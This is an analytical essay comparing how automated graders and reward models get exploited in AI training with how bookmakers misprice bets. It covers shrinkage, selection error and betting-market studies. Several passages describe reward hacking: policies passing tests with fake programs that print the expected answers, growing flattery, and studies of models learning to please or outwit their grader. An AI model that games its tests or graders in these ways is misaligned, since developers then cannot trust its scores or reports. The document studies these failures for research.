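# Predicting where reward models and automated graders can be exploited, using evidence from betting markets

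## How graders score outputs and how bookmakers set odds

Developers train AI language models partly by trial and error. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an output, an automated grader scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The grader can be a reward model, which is a neural network trained on comparisons between outputs; a rubric grader, which is a language model that checks an output against a written list of weighted criteria; or a suite of software tests. The score only approximates the quality developers want. A grader can be right on average and still score some kinds of output too highly. Training then pushes the policy towards those outputs, and the score rises without a matching rise in quality. Researchers call this reward hacking, or exploitation of the grader.

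Bookmakers have a similar problem. They post odds on many outcomes, and skilled customers pick the odds that are too generous. If these errors were predictable, for example in bets that few people place and that bookmakers price from general averages, then betting research might suggest where to look for weak spots in graders. This is an analogy, not an established theory, and the betting evidence is mixed.

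### Reward models, rubrics and tests

Reward models rest on people's judgements of which output is better. Most people can make such judgements even when there is no correct answer, as when they choose between two poems. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert observes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that people can reliably tell the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves. Developers therefore show annotators two outputs for the same prompt and record which one they prefer. Annotators may also record how strong the preference was. Anthropic's early interface used an eight-point scale that did not allow ties. Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards the information about strength.

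The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns the pairs into scores. It assumes that each output has a score r, and that the chance of an annotator preferring output A to output B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If the network scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that an annotator prefers A. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a three-point lead for A gives 95. To fit the network, the developer calculates the probability that the current scores give to the annotator's actual choice in each pair, then adjusts the network to raise that probability. The correction to the scores is proportional to how far the probability falls short of 1. In the first example, the shortfall is 0.27 if the annotator chose A and 0.73 if the annotator chose B, so the correction is almost three times as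 strong for B.

This formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding ten points to every output for a prompt changes no probability, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Every pair also adjusts the same network, so the score for an unusual prompt depends largely on what the network has learnt from more common ones. A single score combines many factors, and Lambert's list of them includes helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, the annotator's culture and the interface the annotator used.

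A rubric grader scores an output against a list of criteria, so it needs no comparisons. Someone writes the criteria for a prompt and gives each a weight, and a language model judges which ones the output meets. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for asking about current medicines and 2 for plain wording. An output that meets the first and last criteria earns 7 points out of 10. The list may omit something that matters, or the language model may mark a criterion as met when the output only appears to meet it.

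A test suite grades outputs with code instead of judgement. For a programming task, it runs the submitted program and compares the results with the expected ones; for a mathematics problem, it can compare the final answer with a known one. Code can also check some ordinary instructions, such as one of Lambert's examples, a prompt that asks for a description of the ocean entirely in lower case. The same output always gets the same score, but the tests check only what their writer thought of, so a program that merely prints the expected values for the tested inputs also passes.

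### Training against the score

The training loop is much the same for all these graders. The policy generates several outputs for a prompt, the grader scores them, and the reinforcement-learning procedure adjusts the policy so that outputs with above-average scores become more likely and the rest less likely. The loop repeats many thousands of times with new prompts.

Left alone, the loop can carry the policy a long way from sensible text. Developers therefore often subtract a KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler, which is a cost on how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the starting model. For a single output the sum is:

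net value = score − β × ln(policy's probability ÷ starting model's probability)

The developer chooses β, the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the policy now writes an output twenty times as often as the starting model did, the penalty on that output is about 0.3, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. If the output scores 1.5, its net value is about 1.2. An output that scores 1.3 and has become no more common now has a higher net value, so training moves the policy back towards it. The policy is optimal when every output has the same net value, and this condition gives an exact formula for the trained policy.

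Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) calls the KL penalty the main tool used in practice to avoid optimizing too hard against a grader. The talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* says the penalty "seems to work okay" but argues for measuring distance with the chi-squared divergence instead. Neither measure makes the grader more accurate. Lambert describes a recurring pattern in which the training score keeps climbing while results on separate evaluations peak and then fall.

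### Odds, margin and implied probability

Decimal odds are the amount a bookmaker pays back on a winning one-unit bet, including the stake. *Basics of Betting Markets* (Whelan, 2026), a set of lecture notes from University College Dublin, uses the bookmaker Paddy Power's odds for a football match on 10 January 2026: 2.625 for a Tottenham win, 3.4 for a draw and 2.5 for an Aston Villa win. A winning €1 bet on Villa would return €2.50.

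If the bookmaker took no margin, dividing one by each of the odds would give the three probabilities, which would add up to one. Here the inverses are 0.381, 0.294 and 0.400, which add up to 1.075 because of the margin. One divided by 1.075 is 0.93, so the bookmaker expects to pay back 93 cents of each euro staked and keep 7, a margin of 7 per cent. Dividing each inverse by 1.075 removes the margin and gives implied probabilities of 35.4 per cent for Tottenham, 27.4 per cent for the draw and 37.2 per cent for Villa.

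Villa's 2–1 win doesn't show whether the estimate of 37.2 per cent was right. To profit, a bettor needs an estimate that is better by enough to make a bet profitable. At odds of 2.5, a bet on Villa breaks even if Villa's true chance of winning is 40 per cent, so a bettor who correctly puts it at 39 per cent has found an error in the price but would still lose money on average by betting. At 42 per cent, the expected return is 0.42 × 2.5, or €1.05 for each euro bet.

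This assumes that the odds start from an estimate of probability. In a popular account, the bookmaker instead moves the price until equal money sits on both sides, pays the winners out of the losers' stakes and keeps the commission. Levitt (2004), in *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets*, tested that account with records of how many bets each side attracted, which researchers seldom get to see. The working-paper version, Levitt (2002), *How Do Markets Function*, describes the data in full. In the 2001–02 season of American professional football, 285 people paid $250 each to enter an online bookmaker's contest. Every week they picked five games against the point spread, a handicap on the stronger team that makes each side of the bet roughly an even chance. They made 19,770 picks on 242 games.

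In the median game almost two-thirds of the picks fell on one side, and favourites drew about 61 per cent of picks overall. Levitt argues that the bookmaker knew bettors liked favourites and set the spread slightly against them. Picks on favourites playing away won only 47.8 per cent of the time. He calculates that this small skew raised the bookmaker's gross profit by 23 per cent. The bookmaker can skew the spread only so far, because a bettor who stakes 110 to win 100, the usual terms, makes a profit by winning more than 52.4 per cent of bets. Bookmakers seem to have exceeded this limit with away favourites, which beat the spread just 46.7 per cent of the time over 21 seasons. A bettor who had bet against every one of them would have made a small profit.

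Levitt found little sign of individuals who could beat the bookmaker, but the evidence is thin. Entrants with poor records tended to drop out, and about 18 per cent of the possible picks were missing. He filled the gaps with simulated coin tosses, which he acknowledges biases the test against finding skill. His finding that bookmakers do not set odds to balance the money on each side is better supported. Whelan (2026), in *The Book Balancing Myth*, cites a German bookmaker's records in which about 80 per cent of the money backed more than 2.5 goals in a football match, yet the bookmaker did not adjust the odds to discourage it. Whelan and Hegarty (2026), in *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets*, also treat bookmakers as firms that maximise profit, charging most where customers are least sensitive to price. A bookmaker's odds therefore reflect both an estimate and a commercial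 decision, and some of their errors are deliberate.

### Sharp bettors, stake limits and closing odds

A sharp bettor's estimates beat the offered odds often enough to make a profit after the bookmaker's margin. Some bookmakers exclude sharp bettors, while others learn from their bets. *Information and Market Structure* (Whelan, 2026) describes how the second group works. The bookmaker opens with a price from its own statistical model and a low limit on how much a customer may bet. It watches which side customers with good records bet on, moves the odds quickly if most of them choose the same side, and raises the limit once the odds have settled. In effect, the bookmaker accepts early losses in exchange for information. Bookmakers can also limit individual customers. British operators had restricted 2.68 per cent of active accounts in this way, according to the Gambling Commission's *commercial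 restrictions by betting operators*.

Closing odds, the last ones offered before an event starts, have had the most time to adjust to news and informed bets. *Efficiencies and Favourite-Longshot Bias* (Whelan, 2026) finds that odds on English football and American basketball forecast results a little better as the start approaches. Many bettors therefore judge themselves by whether they got better odds than the closing ones. Doing so is a useful sign of skill but doesn't guarantee a profit. In basketball data from Whelan's *The Truth about Closing Line Value*, one group of bets had odds averaging 5 per cent better than the closing odds but made a profit of only 0.2 per cent, because the bookmaker's margin of about 4.5 per cent took nearly all of the advantage.

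### Two meanings of an efficient market

Betting prices can be "efficient" in two senses, which the economists Richard Thaler and William Ziemba distinguished in 1988. A market is weakly efficient if no bet has a positive expected profit after the bookmaker's margin. It is strongly efficient if all bets on an event have the same average return, so that backing the outsider costs a bettor no more in the long run than backing the favourite. *Comparing Two Methods for Testing the Efficiency of Sports Betting Markets* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2024) restates both definitions for bookmakers' odds.

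Hegarty and Whelan tested both strong and weak efficiency on 84,230 European football matches and 55,988 professional tennis matches. They sorted the bets into ten groups by their odds and found that the average return fell as the odds lengthened. This pattern, called the favourite-longshot bias, rules out strong efficiency. No group made money, which is consistent with weak efficiency. Even the 1% of bets with the shortest odds returned only 99.7% of the money staked in football and 98.5% in tennis.

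A market's prices can therefore be wrong in a regular, well-documented way and still offer no profit. *Beating the House* (Ramesh, Mostofa and colleagues, 2019) calls a market inefficient when some strategy consistently profits, and the pattern in the football and tennis data would not meet that standard. The pattern still matters a great deal to anyone looking for errors in prices. It also affects the Tottenham and Villa figures, because the method of removing the margin assumes strong efficiency. Where longshots carry a larger margin than favourites, implied probabilities overstate the longshots' chances.

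### The comparison

With both systems described, the parts line up as follows.

| Training | Betting | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | Bookmaker | Puts a number on each case, including cases it has seldom met |
| Score | Price | Can be more generous than the case deserves |
| Policy | Sharp bettor | Moves towards generous numbers |
| Rare prompt type | Little-traded bet | Gives little direct evidence, so the number leans on commoner cases |
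| KL penalty | Cost of betting, chiefly the margin | Makes it expensive to act on an error |

The policy, however, is rewarded with the score itself, whereas a bettor's return depends on the real outcome. Odds of 2.5 on a team with a 45 per cent chance are generous, but they pay only if the team wins, and a sharp bettor has to know something about football that the bookmaker has missed. The policy can benefit from a grader's error without any such knowledge. If a rubric grader gives 0.9 to an output that deserves 0.5, the training procedure reinforces that output just as it would one that deserved 0.9. The training loop also has no equivalent of settlement, when a result comes in and a bookmaker with a bad price loses money. The grader is not penalised for over-scoring an output, and the error can remain until someone checks the output by other means.

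The comparison in the last row of the table is also weaker than it looks, because a bookmaker's margin sets a threshold and the KL penalty does not. The bettor who put Villa at 39 per cent was right about the error but had no reason to bet, because the error was smaller than the margin. Under the KL penalty, the first small shift towards an over-scored output is hardly penalised, since the policy is still close to the starting model. Even a slight error in the score therefore shifts the policy some way towards that output.

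## Why a price that is right on average can still be beaten

A bookmaker that takes bets on how many points a basketball player will score often has only a few games to go on. Suppose that the true scoring averages of players in a league have a mean of 15 points a game and a standard deviation of 5. Each player's points also vary from game to game around his own average, with a standard deviation of 8. One player has averaged 23 over his last four games. He is probably better than the typical player, but has probably also been lucky.

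### Pooled pricing as shrinkage

The best estimate of his true average lies between 15 and 23, and the variances determine where. True averages have a variance of 5², or 25. An average over four games has a noise variance of 8² ÷ 4, or 16. The weight on the player's own record is therefore

w = 25 ÷ (25 + 16) = 0.61

and the estimate is 15 + 0.61 × (23 − 15) = 19.9 points. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because the formula pulls an individual record towards the average of the group. After one game the weight would be only 0.28, and after forty it would be 0.94. Pooled pricing is shrinkage with a small weight on the case itself: the bookmaker has little direct evidence, so the price comes mostly from commoner cases.

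If the points follow normal distributions, no other estimate from the same data has a smaller average squared error. This estimate is also right on average, since the true averages of all players who score 23 a game over four games are centred on 19.9. But some of those players have just moved from the bench into the starting line-up. Suppose that new starters average 21 points, with the same spread of 5. A bettor who knows that this player is a new starter shrinks his four-game average towards 21 instead of 15 and gets 22.2. If the bookmaker offers an even bet on whether the player will score more than 19.9, he has about a 61 per cent chance of doing so, well above the 52.4 per cent the bettor needs to break even at the usual odds.

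The bookmaker's arithmetic was correct, but the bettor compared the player with a more suitable group. If a quarter of the players with this record are new starters, the rest must average about 19.1, so the bookmaker's number is too low for the new starters and slightly too high for the rest. These errors cancel across the whole group, but that doesn't protect the bookmaker if bettors know which players are new starters.

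More common prompts influence a reward model's scores for unusual ones in a similar way, although the model doesn't calculate a weight of this kind for each prompt. Developers also restrain the network during training, for instance by penalising large weights or stopping early. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes how such restraints pull outputs towards the middle in classifiers trained to treat some mistakes as more serious than others. In the extreme, the classifier gives nearly the same output to two kinds of case that call for different decisions, and later adjustments can't separate them.

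Shrinkage describes a test suite less well, because a test suite doesn't use averages. It still gives the same result to any two programs that behave alike on the tested inputs, even if they differ on other inputs.

### Selection error

Choosing the highest of several noisy scores produces an overestimate even if nobody has special knowledge. Suppose a grader scores ten equally good answers, each with an independent, normally distributed error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The answer with the top score is the one with the largest error, and that error averages 1.54. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) credits Smith and Winkler with naming this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

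*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the general rule that, for equally good items, the over-estimate equals the standard deviation of the error times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. This expected maximum grows slowly, from about 2.5 when N is 100 to about 3.2 when N is 1,000. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) states the classical result that it never exceeds the square root of twice the natural logarithm of N.

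Real answers differ in quality, which makes selection more useful. If true quality also has a standard deviation of 1, the top score of ten averages 2.18. Half of that is real, so the chosen answer is on average 1.09 better than a random one, and the other half is error. Error can make up much more of the score when most candidates are bad. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a proposed change that would make a system worse by e, measured with noise of standard deviation e. A procedure that accepts any change with a positive measurement will accept this one about 16 per cent of the time. When it does, the measurement overstates the effect by 1.53e on average, so the harmful change looks like an improvement of about 0.5e.

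Shrinkage corrects this error. When half of the variation in scores reflects real quality, halving every score lowers the top one from 2.18 to 1.09, which is that answer's true expected quality. When all ten answers are equally good, the correct weight on the scores is zero, so all ten get the same score. Arbuzov therefore restricts the rule to evaluators who do not shrink their estimates. The basketball bookmaker has already made this correction, so the players with the highest predicted totals do not fall short of those predictions as a group, but the bettor who knew about the new starter could still make money.

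Adding graders reduces only the errors they don't share. In Arbuzov's model, twelve graders whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent graders. The panel's random noise still averages out, so it is more consistent than a single member but almost as biased.

The over-estimate does not depend on noise either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case with unlimited, noise-free data spread evenly over all the possible treatments. The fitted model is too simple for the true curve but accurate on average across the range. It recommends a treatment at the very end of the range, where it predicts a benefit but the true outcome is zero. The error comes from the model's shape, so more data of the same kind would not correct it. Optimisation assigns every case to that one treatment, which makes the model's average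 accuracy irrelevant. The construction is artificial, but a reward model trained on ordinary outputs and then used to push a policy towards extreme ones can have the same fault.

### Informed selection

The bettor who knew about the new starter had a different kind of advantage. Economists usually call the resulting loss adverse selection, and Glosten and Milgrom set out the standard model of it in 1985. In their model, a dealer posts buying and selling prices, and some customers know more than the dealer does.

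For example, a dealer trades a contract that pays €1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and the chance is exactly one half. One customer in ten knows the outcome, and the other nine buy or sell at random. A price of 50 cents is right on average across events but wrong on average across trades, because informed customers buy only when the event will happen and sell only when it won't. At that price, the dealer loses 50 cents on every informed trade and breaks even on average on the rest. To cover the loss, the dealer must charge buyers 55 cents and pay sellers 45. The dealer then loses 45 cents to each informed buyer and recovers it from nine uninformed buyers, who overpay by 5 cents each.

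*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) summarises how Shin applied a similar idea to bookmakers in the early 1990s. Shin's bookmaker protects itself from insiders by shortening its odds, which produces a favourite-longshot bias even if ordinary bettors are unbiased. If there are enough insiders, the bookmaker stops offering the bet. Levitt's football bookmaker seems to have faced no such threat from insiders.

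Informed selection and selection error need different remedies. Better shrinkage removes selection error, but someone who can distinguish between cases that share a price can still beat that price, even if it is perfectly shrunk. We need to work out what training against a score does to tell which of the two a policy causes.

### What training does to a pooled score

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives every output the same net value. Writing c for that value gives

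score − β × ln(trained probability ÷ starting probability) = c

and solving for the trained probability gives

trained probability = starting probability × exp(score ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Gans calls this exponential tilting and shows that it can amplify the effect of a reward that is out of line with true quality. With β at 0.3, an output that the grader over-scores by 0.3 becomes 2.7 times as common, relative to the others, as it would have been with a correct score. An error of 0.9 multiplies it by 20.

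Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another removes Z. If the two have the same score, the exponential terms cancel too, and the outputs keep the relative frequencies they had in the starting model. Training a policy only on scores therefore does not make it favour the worse of two outputs with equal scores, whereas an informed bettor would pick out the worse one. Training instead causes selection error, because it moves the policy towards outputs with high scores, some of which are high by mistake. This error is more persistent than in the example of ten answers, because the same grader, with the same faults, scores the policy's outputs thousands of times.

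Even without informed selection, training can fill a model's output with bad answers if they are easier to produce than good ones. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of the starting model's programs solve a task properly and 1 per cent are fakes that just print the expected answers to the tests. Both kinds score 1, and everything else scores 0. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the frequency of both kinds, relative to programs that score 0, by about 22,000. More than 99 per cent of the programs now pass, but about 90 per cent of all programs are fakes and only 9 per cent are proper solutions. The ratio of fakes to solutions is still ten to one, as it was at the start, because training favoured both equally.

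Pooled pricing can do damage even if the average score is exactly right. Suppose that citing sources adds 1 to the true quality of an answer on 95 per cent of prompts and subtracts 1 on the other 5 per cent, perhaps because users with those prompts want a short message that they can read aloud. A grader that can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart gives citations their average value, 0.95 − 0.05, or +0.9, everywhere. The starting model cites sources 10 per cent of the time, and β is 0.3. The trained citation rate is

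0.1 × e³ ÷ (0.1 × e³ + 0.9) = 0.69

As a check, the net value of citing is 0.9 − 0.3 × ln(0.69 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.32, and the net value of not citing is 0 − 0.3 × ln(0.31 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.32.

| | Common prompts (95%) | Rare prompts (5%) | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation rate | 10% to 69% | 10% to 69% | 10% to 69% |
| Change in score | +0.53 | +0.53 | +0.53 |
| Change in true quality | +0.59 | −0.59 | +0.53 |

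Average score and average true quality rise together, so a developer comparing only the averages would conclude that the grader works. But on the rare prompts, the score rises by 0.53 while true quality falls by 0.59. An informed bettor in the policy's position would cite sources only on the rare prompts, where the grader's score is too high. The policy cites them on all prompts, and the harm on the rare ones is a side effect of a change that helps on the common ones.

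A stronger KL penalty reduces the harm and the benefit by the same proportion. With β at 1, the citation rate reaches only 21 per cent, and true quality rises by about 0.11 on common prompts and falls by about 0.11 on rare ones. A grader that distinguished between the two kinds of prompt would do better than any setting of β. With β at 0.3, it would raise the citation rate to 76 per cent on common prompts and cut it to 0.4 per cent on rare ones, for an average gain in true quality of 0.63 instead of 0.53.

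### Averaging over hidden groups of people

The citation example assumed that the pooled grader arrives at the true average, +0.9, but a reward model fitted to comparisons may not. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what such a model learns when its input leaves out something that influenced the annotators, such as who they were or what instructions they had. It proves that, given unlimited comparisons, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks outputs by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that gives each output's average chance of winning a comparison against the alternatives. The Borda count depends on how often people prefer an output, not on how much they gain from it.

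Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. In an illustration with invented figures, 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of value from an answer that mentions the grant, and the other 20 per cent, the low-income students, gain 10. The average effect is a gain of 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But that answer loses four comparisons in five, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns a 20 per cent win rate into a score 1.39 below the alternative's. The score would be the same if the low-income students gained 100.

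In the citation example, the result is worse than the pooled average. If each comparison uses only one kind of prompt and annotators always choose the better answer, answers with citations win 95 per cent of the time. A reward model that cannot tell the two kinds of prompt apart then scores answers with citations 2.94 higher. If citing did 30 units of harm on the rare prompts instead of 1, it would lower quality by 0.55 on average, but the model would still give citations the same lead. Such a grader can therefore be wrong on average even when it agrees with most of its annotators.

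Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that if the hidden differences act like random noise with the same distribution for every output, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average value. The problem arises when some outputs divide people more than others do. In their simulation, options are numbers between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 are worth their own number to everyone, while options above 0.8 are worth double their number to half the people and nothing to the rest. Under the Borda count, an option worth 0.9 on average ranks level with one worth 0.4, and the scores fitted in the simulation closely followed the Borda count. No method can avoid such errors in every case using comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Records of how strongly annotators felt might supply some of the missing information, but according to Lambert, almost everyone discards them.

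The group then looked for the effect in a public Anthropic dataset. Annotators had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the reward model's input did not include which criterion they had used. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7 per cent of pairs, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. A model trained only on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4 per cent of pairs, and one trained on both halves did so in 25.1 per cent. The researchers did not train a policy against these models, so the experiment shows the direction in which training would push a policy, but not how far the policy would move.

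They also trained a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. In the better version, ranking answers by the low end of the range cut the rate of harmful preferences to 13.4 per cent, with helpfulness accuracy about two points below the ordinary model's. A grader can therefore learn to flag some merged cases from the data without anyone labelling the groups.

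*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) goes further, arguing that an averaged reward model cannot tell unanimous agreement among annotators from an even split, and that averaging creates spurious patterns for policies to exploit. The first claim is too strong, because the gap in score is wide when annotators agree and narrow when they are divided. But the score can't distinguish an even split between people with strong opposing views from a choice to which everyone is indifferent. The second claim is plausible, but it comes from a position paper, and the Borda result doesn't establish it. That result explains why some answers get the wrong score, not whether averaging creates new patterns.

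### Strategies that pay across tasks

An exploit such as printing expected test answers works in one kind of task, but other habits raise the score in many. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common in a model. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that earn reward across environments, such as working out what is rewarded and doing that.

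Suppose training uses a hundred kinds of task in equal numbers. A local trick raises the score by 0.5 on one of them, and a general habit raises it by 0.05 on all of them. The exponential formula describes the finished policy, which favors the trick on its own task because 0.5 is more than 0.05. But training may stop long before that point. The trick applies to one prompt in a hundred, so it adds 0.005 to the average score, while the habit adds 0.05 and is reinforced on every prompt. Doubling the number of kinds of task without training for longer halves how often each local trick is reinforced and doesn't change how often the habit is reinforced. The argument depends on the habit carrying over from one task to another, which needs to be measured.

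If the prediction holds, a search for badly scored niches will miss part of the problem. The prediction also complicates the claim that policies do not engage in informed selection. A policy that reasons about its grader can use what it learned in earlier training, including what tests and rubrics usually overlook. It may then directly produce an over-scored output that random sampling would rarely find. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, warns against equating such reasoning with exploitation. A well-known game-playing program exploited its reward by driving a boat in circles to collect points, though it had no concept of reward. A model may also consider faking its test results but do the task properly because it decides that another grader would probably catch it.

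Evidence that training produces this kind of reasoning is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of a model from different stages of training what its grader liked and what another authority liked, then observed which one each version tried to please. They reported a shift towards the grader over training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the procedure on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The two studies used different models and training runs, so the effect may depend on details that nobody has yet isolated.

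### Where the comparison with a bookmaker fails

Errors in betting odds tend to shrink as people bet on them. If a bookmaker sets the new starter's line at 19.9 points and he scores more than that in most games, the bookmaker will pay the winners and raise the line within a week or two. Bettors' stakes may move it sooner. A frozen grader is never corrected by results in this way, so training against it makes an over-scored output more common without reducing the error in its score. The KL penalty is the training loop's only equivalent of a bookmaker's stake limits.

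Bookmakers and dealers can afford some losses to informed customers because other customers overpay. Bartlett and O'Hara measured this using 41.6 million trades on Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 or nothing. They calculated the profits of market makers, the traders who post standing offers for others to accept. Informed trading was heaviest in contracts about a named person or company, such as whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. On these contracts, market makers lost 23.13 cents when they lost and gained only 16.34 cents when they won, but they won 63.4 per cent of the time. They made an average of 1.91 cents a contract, more than twice their profit on contracts about economic and market indices, because optimistic traders overpaid for "yes" by enough to cover the losses to informed traders.

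All the outputs a grader scores in training come from the policy, which moves towards whatever the grader over-scores. The grader has no equivalent of a bookmaker's optimistic customers, so the commercial reasons a bookmaker might have for knowingly leaving a sub-market mispriced don't apply. If an over-scored region remains, the developer probably hasn't noticed it or can't easily correct it.

The policy is also worse than a bettor at searching. A bettor can compare every price on offer before staking anything, whereas the policy learns an output's score only by producing that output. If a training run samples 64 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts, an output with a starting probability of one in a billion has less than one chance in a thousand of appearing, so its score is very unlikely to affect training. The exponential formula leaves out this limit because it describes a policy that has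 taken every possible output into account. Training can still reach rare outputs gradually. If a slightly flattering answer scores a little better than a plain one, training makes flattery more common, and the policy can then sample stronger versions that were once too rare to appear.

A bettor who finds a neglected sub-market can keep betting on it, but a policy cannot choose its prompts, so rare prompts supply little of its training signal. A type that makes up one prompt in a thousand appears about ten times in 10,000 prompts, which may be too few for the policy to learn a trick that works only on that type. A large scoring error on a rare type may therefore go unexploited for a whole training run, so rare prompts are not a simple equivalent of little-traded bets. Habits learnt on common prompts can still carry over to rare ones. In the citation example, the policy could have learnt from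 the common prompts alone to cite sources, and if the habit carried over in full, true quality on the rare prompts would have fallen just as much.

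## What records of betting prices show about which markets stay mispriced

If pooled pricing causes errors, they should be largest on bets that few people place. Economists can check this by comparing old prices with results. Of a thousand bets with an implied probability of 37 per cent, about 370 should win. Luck typically moves the count by about 15 in either direction, so with a thousand bets economists can detect an error of three or four percentage points but will usually miss an error of one. Little-traded bets tend to come from small leagues or rare events, which leave few results to compare, so there is least evidence about the bets where errors should be largest.

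### Lower football divisions

Football is a convenient place to start because its lower divisions presumably attract less betting than its top ones. In *Weak Form Efficiency and Pricing Dynamics in a Competitive Globalised Market Setting*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, Oikonomidis (2013) compared odds with results for 52,865 matches in 22 European leagues between 1999 and 2008. The odds came from Gamebookers, an internet bookmaker with customers in many countries, and odds from William Hill and Ladbrokes led to similar findings.

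For each league, he estimated a number b that shows how the implied probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win relate to the true ones:

true chance of outcome 1 = p₁^b ÷ (p₁^b + p₂^b + p₃^b)

If b is 1, the implied probabilities are right on average. If b is above 1, favourites win more often than their odds imply, which is the favourite-longshot bias. Over all the matches, b was 1.14, so if the odds imply 60 per cent for the favourite, 25 for the draw and 15 for the outsider, the true chances are about 63, 23 and 13 per cent.

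In 13 of the 22 leagues, b was clearly above 1, indicating a bias. These included 10 of the 11 top divisions, all except Spain's, but only three of the 11 lower divisions: the second divisions of France and Italy, and the lowest of Scotland's four divisions. This is nearly the opposite of what a simple theory of thin markets predicts.

Some of these leagues may have passed the test only because the data included too few of their matches. England's Conference, for example, counts as unbiased with an estimate of 1.125, while the French top division counts as biased with 1.128 because its estimate was more precise. It is fairer to compare the estimates themselves, which average about 1.10 in the lower divisions and 1.18 in the top ones. The lower divisions were priced no worse, and probably somewhat better. But Oikonomidis had no record of the money staked on each match, so a match's division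 is only a proxy for betting volume.

### Leagues that differ and odds that do not

Leagues with more unequal teams tended to have more bias, while the size of the bookmaker's margin did not explain the differences between leagues. Oikonomidis measured inequality by how far each team's average goal difference per game was from zero, and this had a correlation of 0.63 with b across the 22 leagues. A second measure, based on how well the odds predicted results, had a correlation of 0.84, but this is inflated because the measure and b come from the same fitted model, and a higher b itself improves the fit. The second divisions of France and Italy were clear exceptions, with a strong bias despite being among the most even leagues in the sample.

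He suggests that odds-setters underestimate how much leagues differ and set similar odds whenever a fairly strong team meets a fairly weak one, which would be pooled pricing. In Greece's top division, where b was about 1.3, a favourite whose odds implied a 60 per cent chance had a true chance of about 67 per cent. In Spain's second division, where b was slightly below 1, the true chance was a little under 60 per cent. Just knowing that the Greek league was lopsided would have given a bettor information that was missing from the odds.

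Pooling can't be the whole explanation. If bookmakers had applied the average league's pattern everywhere, their errors would have cancelled, with favourites underrated in lopsided leagues and overrated in even ones. But only three leagues had estimates below 1, and none was distinguishable from 1. Something else must have made favourites' odds generous in general. Oikonomidis favours the explanation that most customers like to back favourites, so bookmakers competing for customers improve those odds, most of all in leagues where a few strong teams dominate. He can't distinguish this from pooling with his data, which matters because pooling would be a mistake, while improving odds to attract customers would be deliberate.

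Popularity does not determine the direction of the error either. Levitt's bookmaker also knew that customers liked favourites, and so offered slightly worse terms on bets on favourites.

The football bias mostly affected how much customers lost, because it was too small to make most favourites profitable. Bets at odds of 1.5 or less lost 3.4 per cent on average, while bets at odds above 5 lost 28 per cent. If the margin had fallen evenly on all bets, each group would have lost about 10 per cent. The shortest-priced favourites in Italy's top division returned a profit of 2 per cent, but a few small profits would appear by chance across many leagues and twelve bands of odds.

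### Smaller sports and season-long bets

Kochman and Goodwin, in *Market Efficiency and the Women's NBA*, explain why betting prices for the WNBA, the American women's professional basketball league, might contain errors. A new market may have too little participation to keep prices accurate. Paul and Weinbach (2014), in *Market Efficiency and Behavioral Biases in the WNBA Betting Market*, examined the seasons from 2007 to 2012 and found that bettors strongly preferred the best teams, especially when those teams played away, as they do in the men's league. Betting against these popular choices did not earn a statistically significant profit. The survey *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for Their Investigation* (Baumer, Matthews and Nguyen, 2023) lists this result among mostly unsuccessful attempts to beat betting markets.

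The older studies that Oikonomidis reviews find much the same pricing in college and professional American football, even though college football has many more teams and most of them get little national attention. Golec and Tamarkin found that odds underrated outsiders in both professional and college games between 1973 and 1987, which is the reverse of the usual bias. Dare and McDonald found both markets efficient except for the Super Bowl, the professional championship game and one of the most heavily bet events in sport. Paul and colleagues found college prices generally accurate, although certain kinds of outsider won more often than expected.

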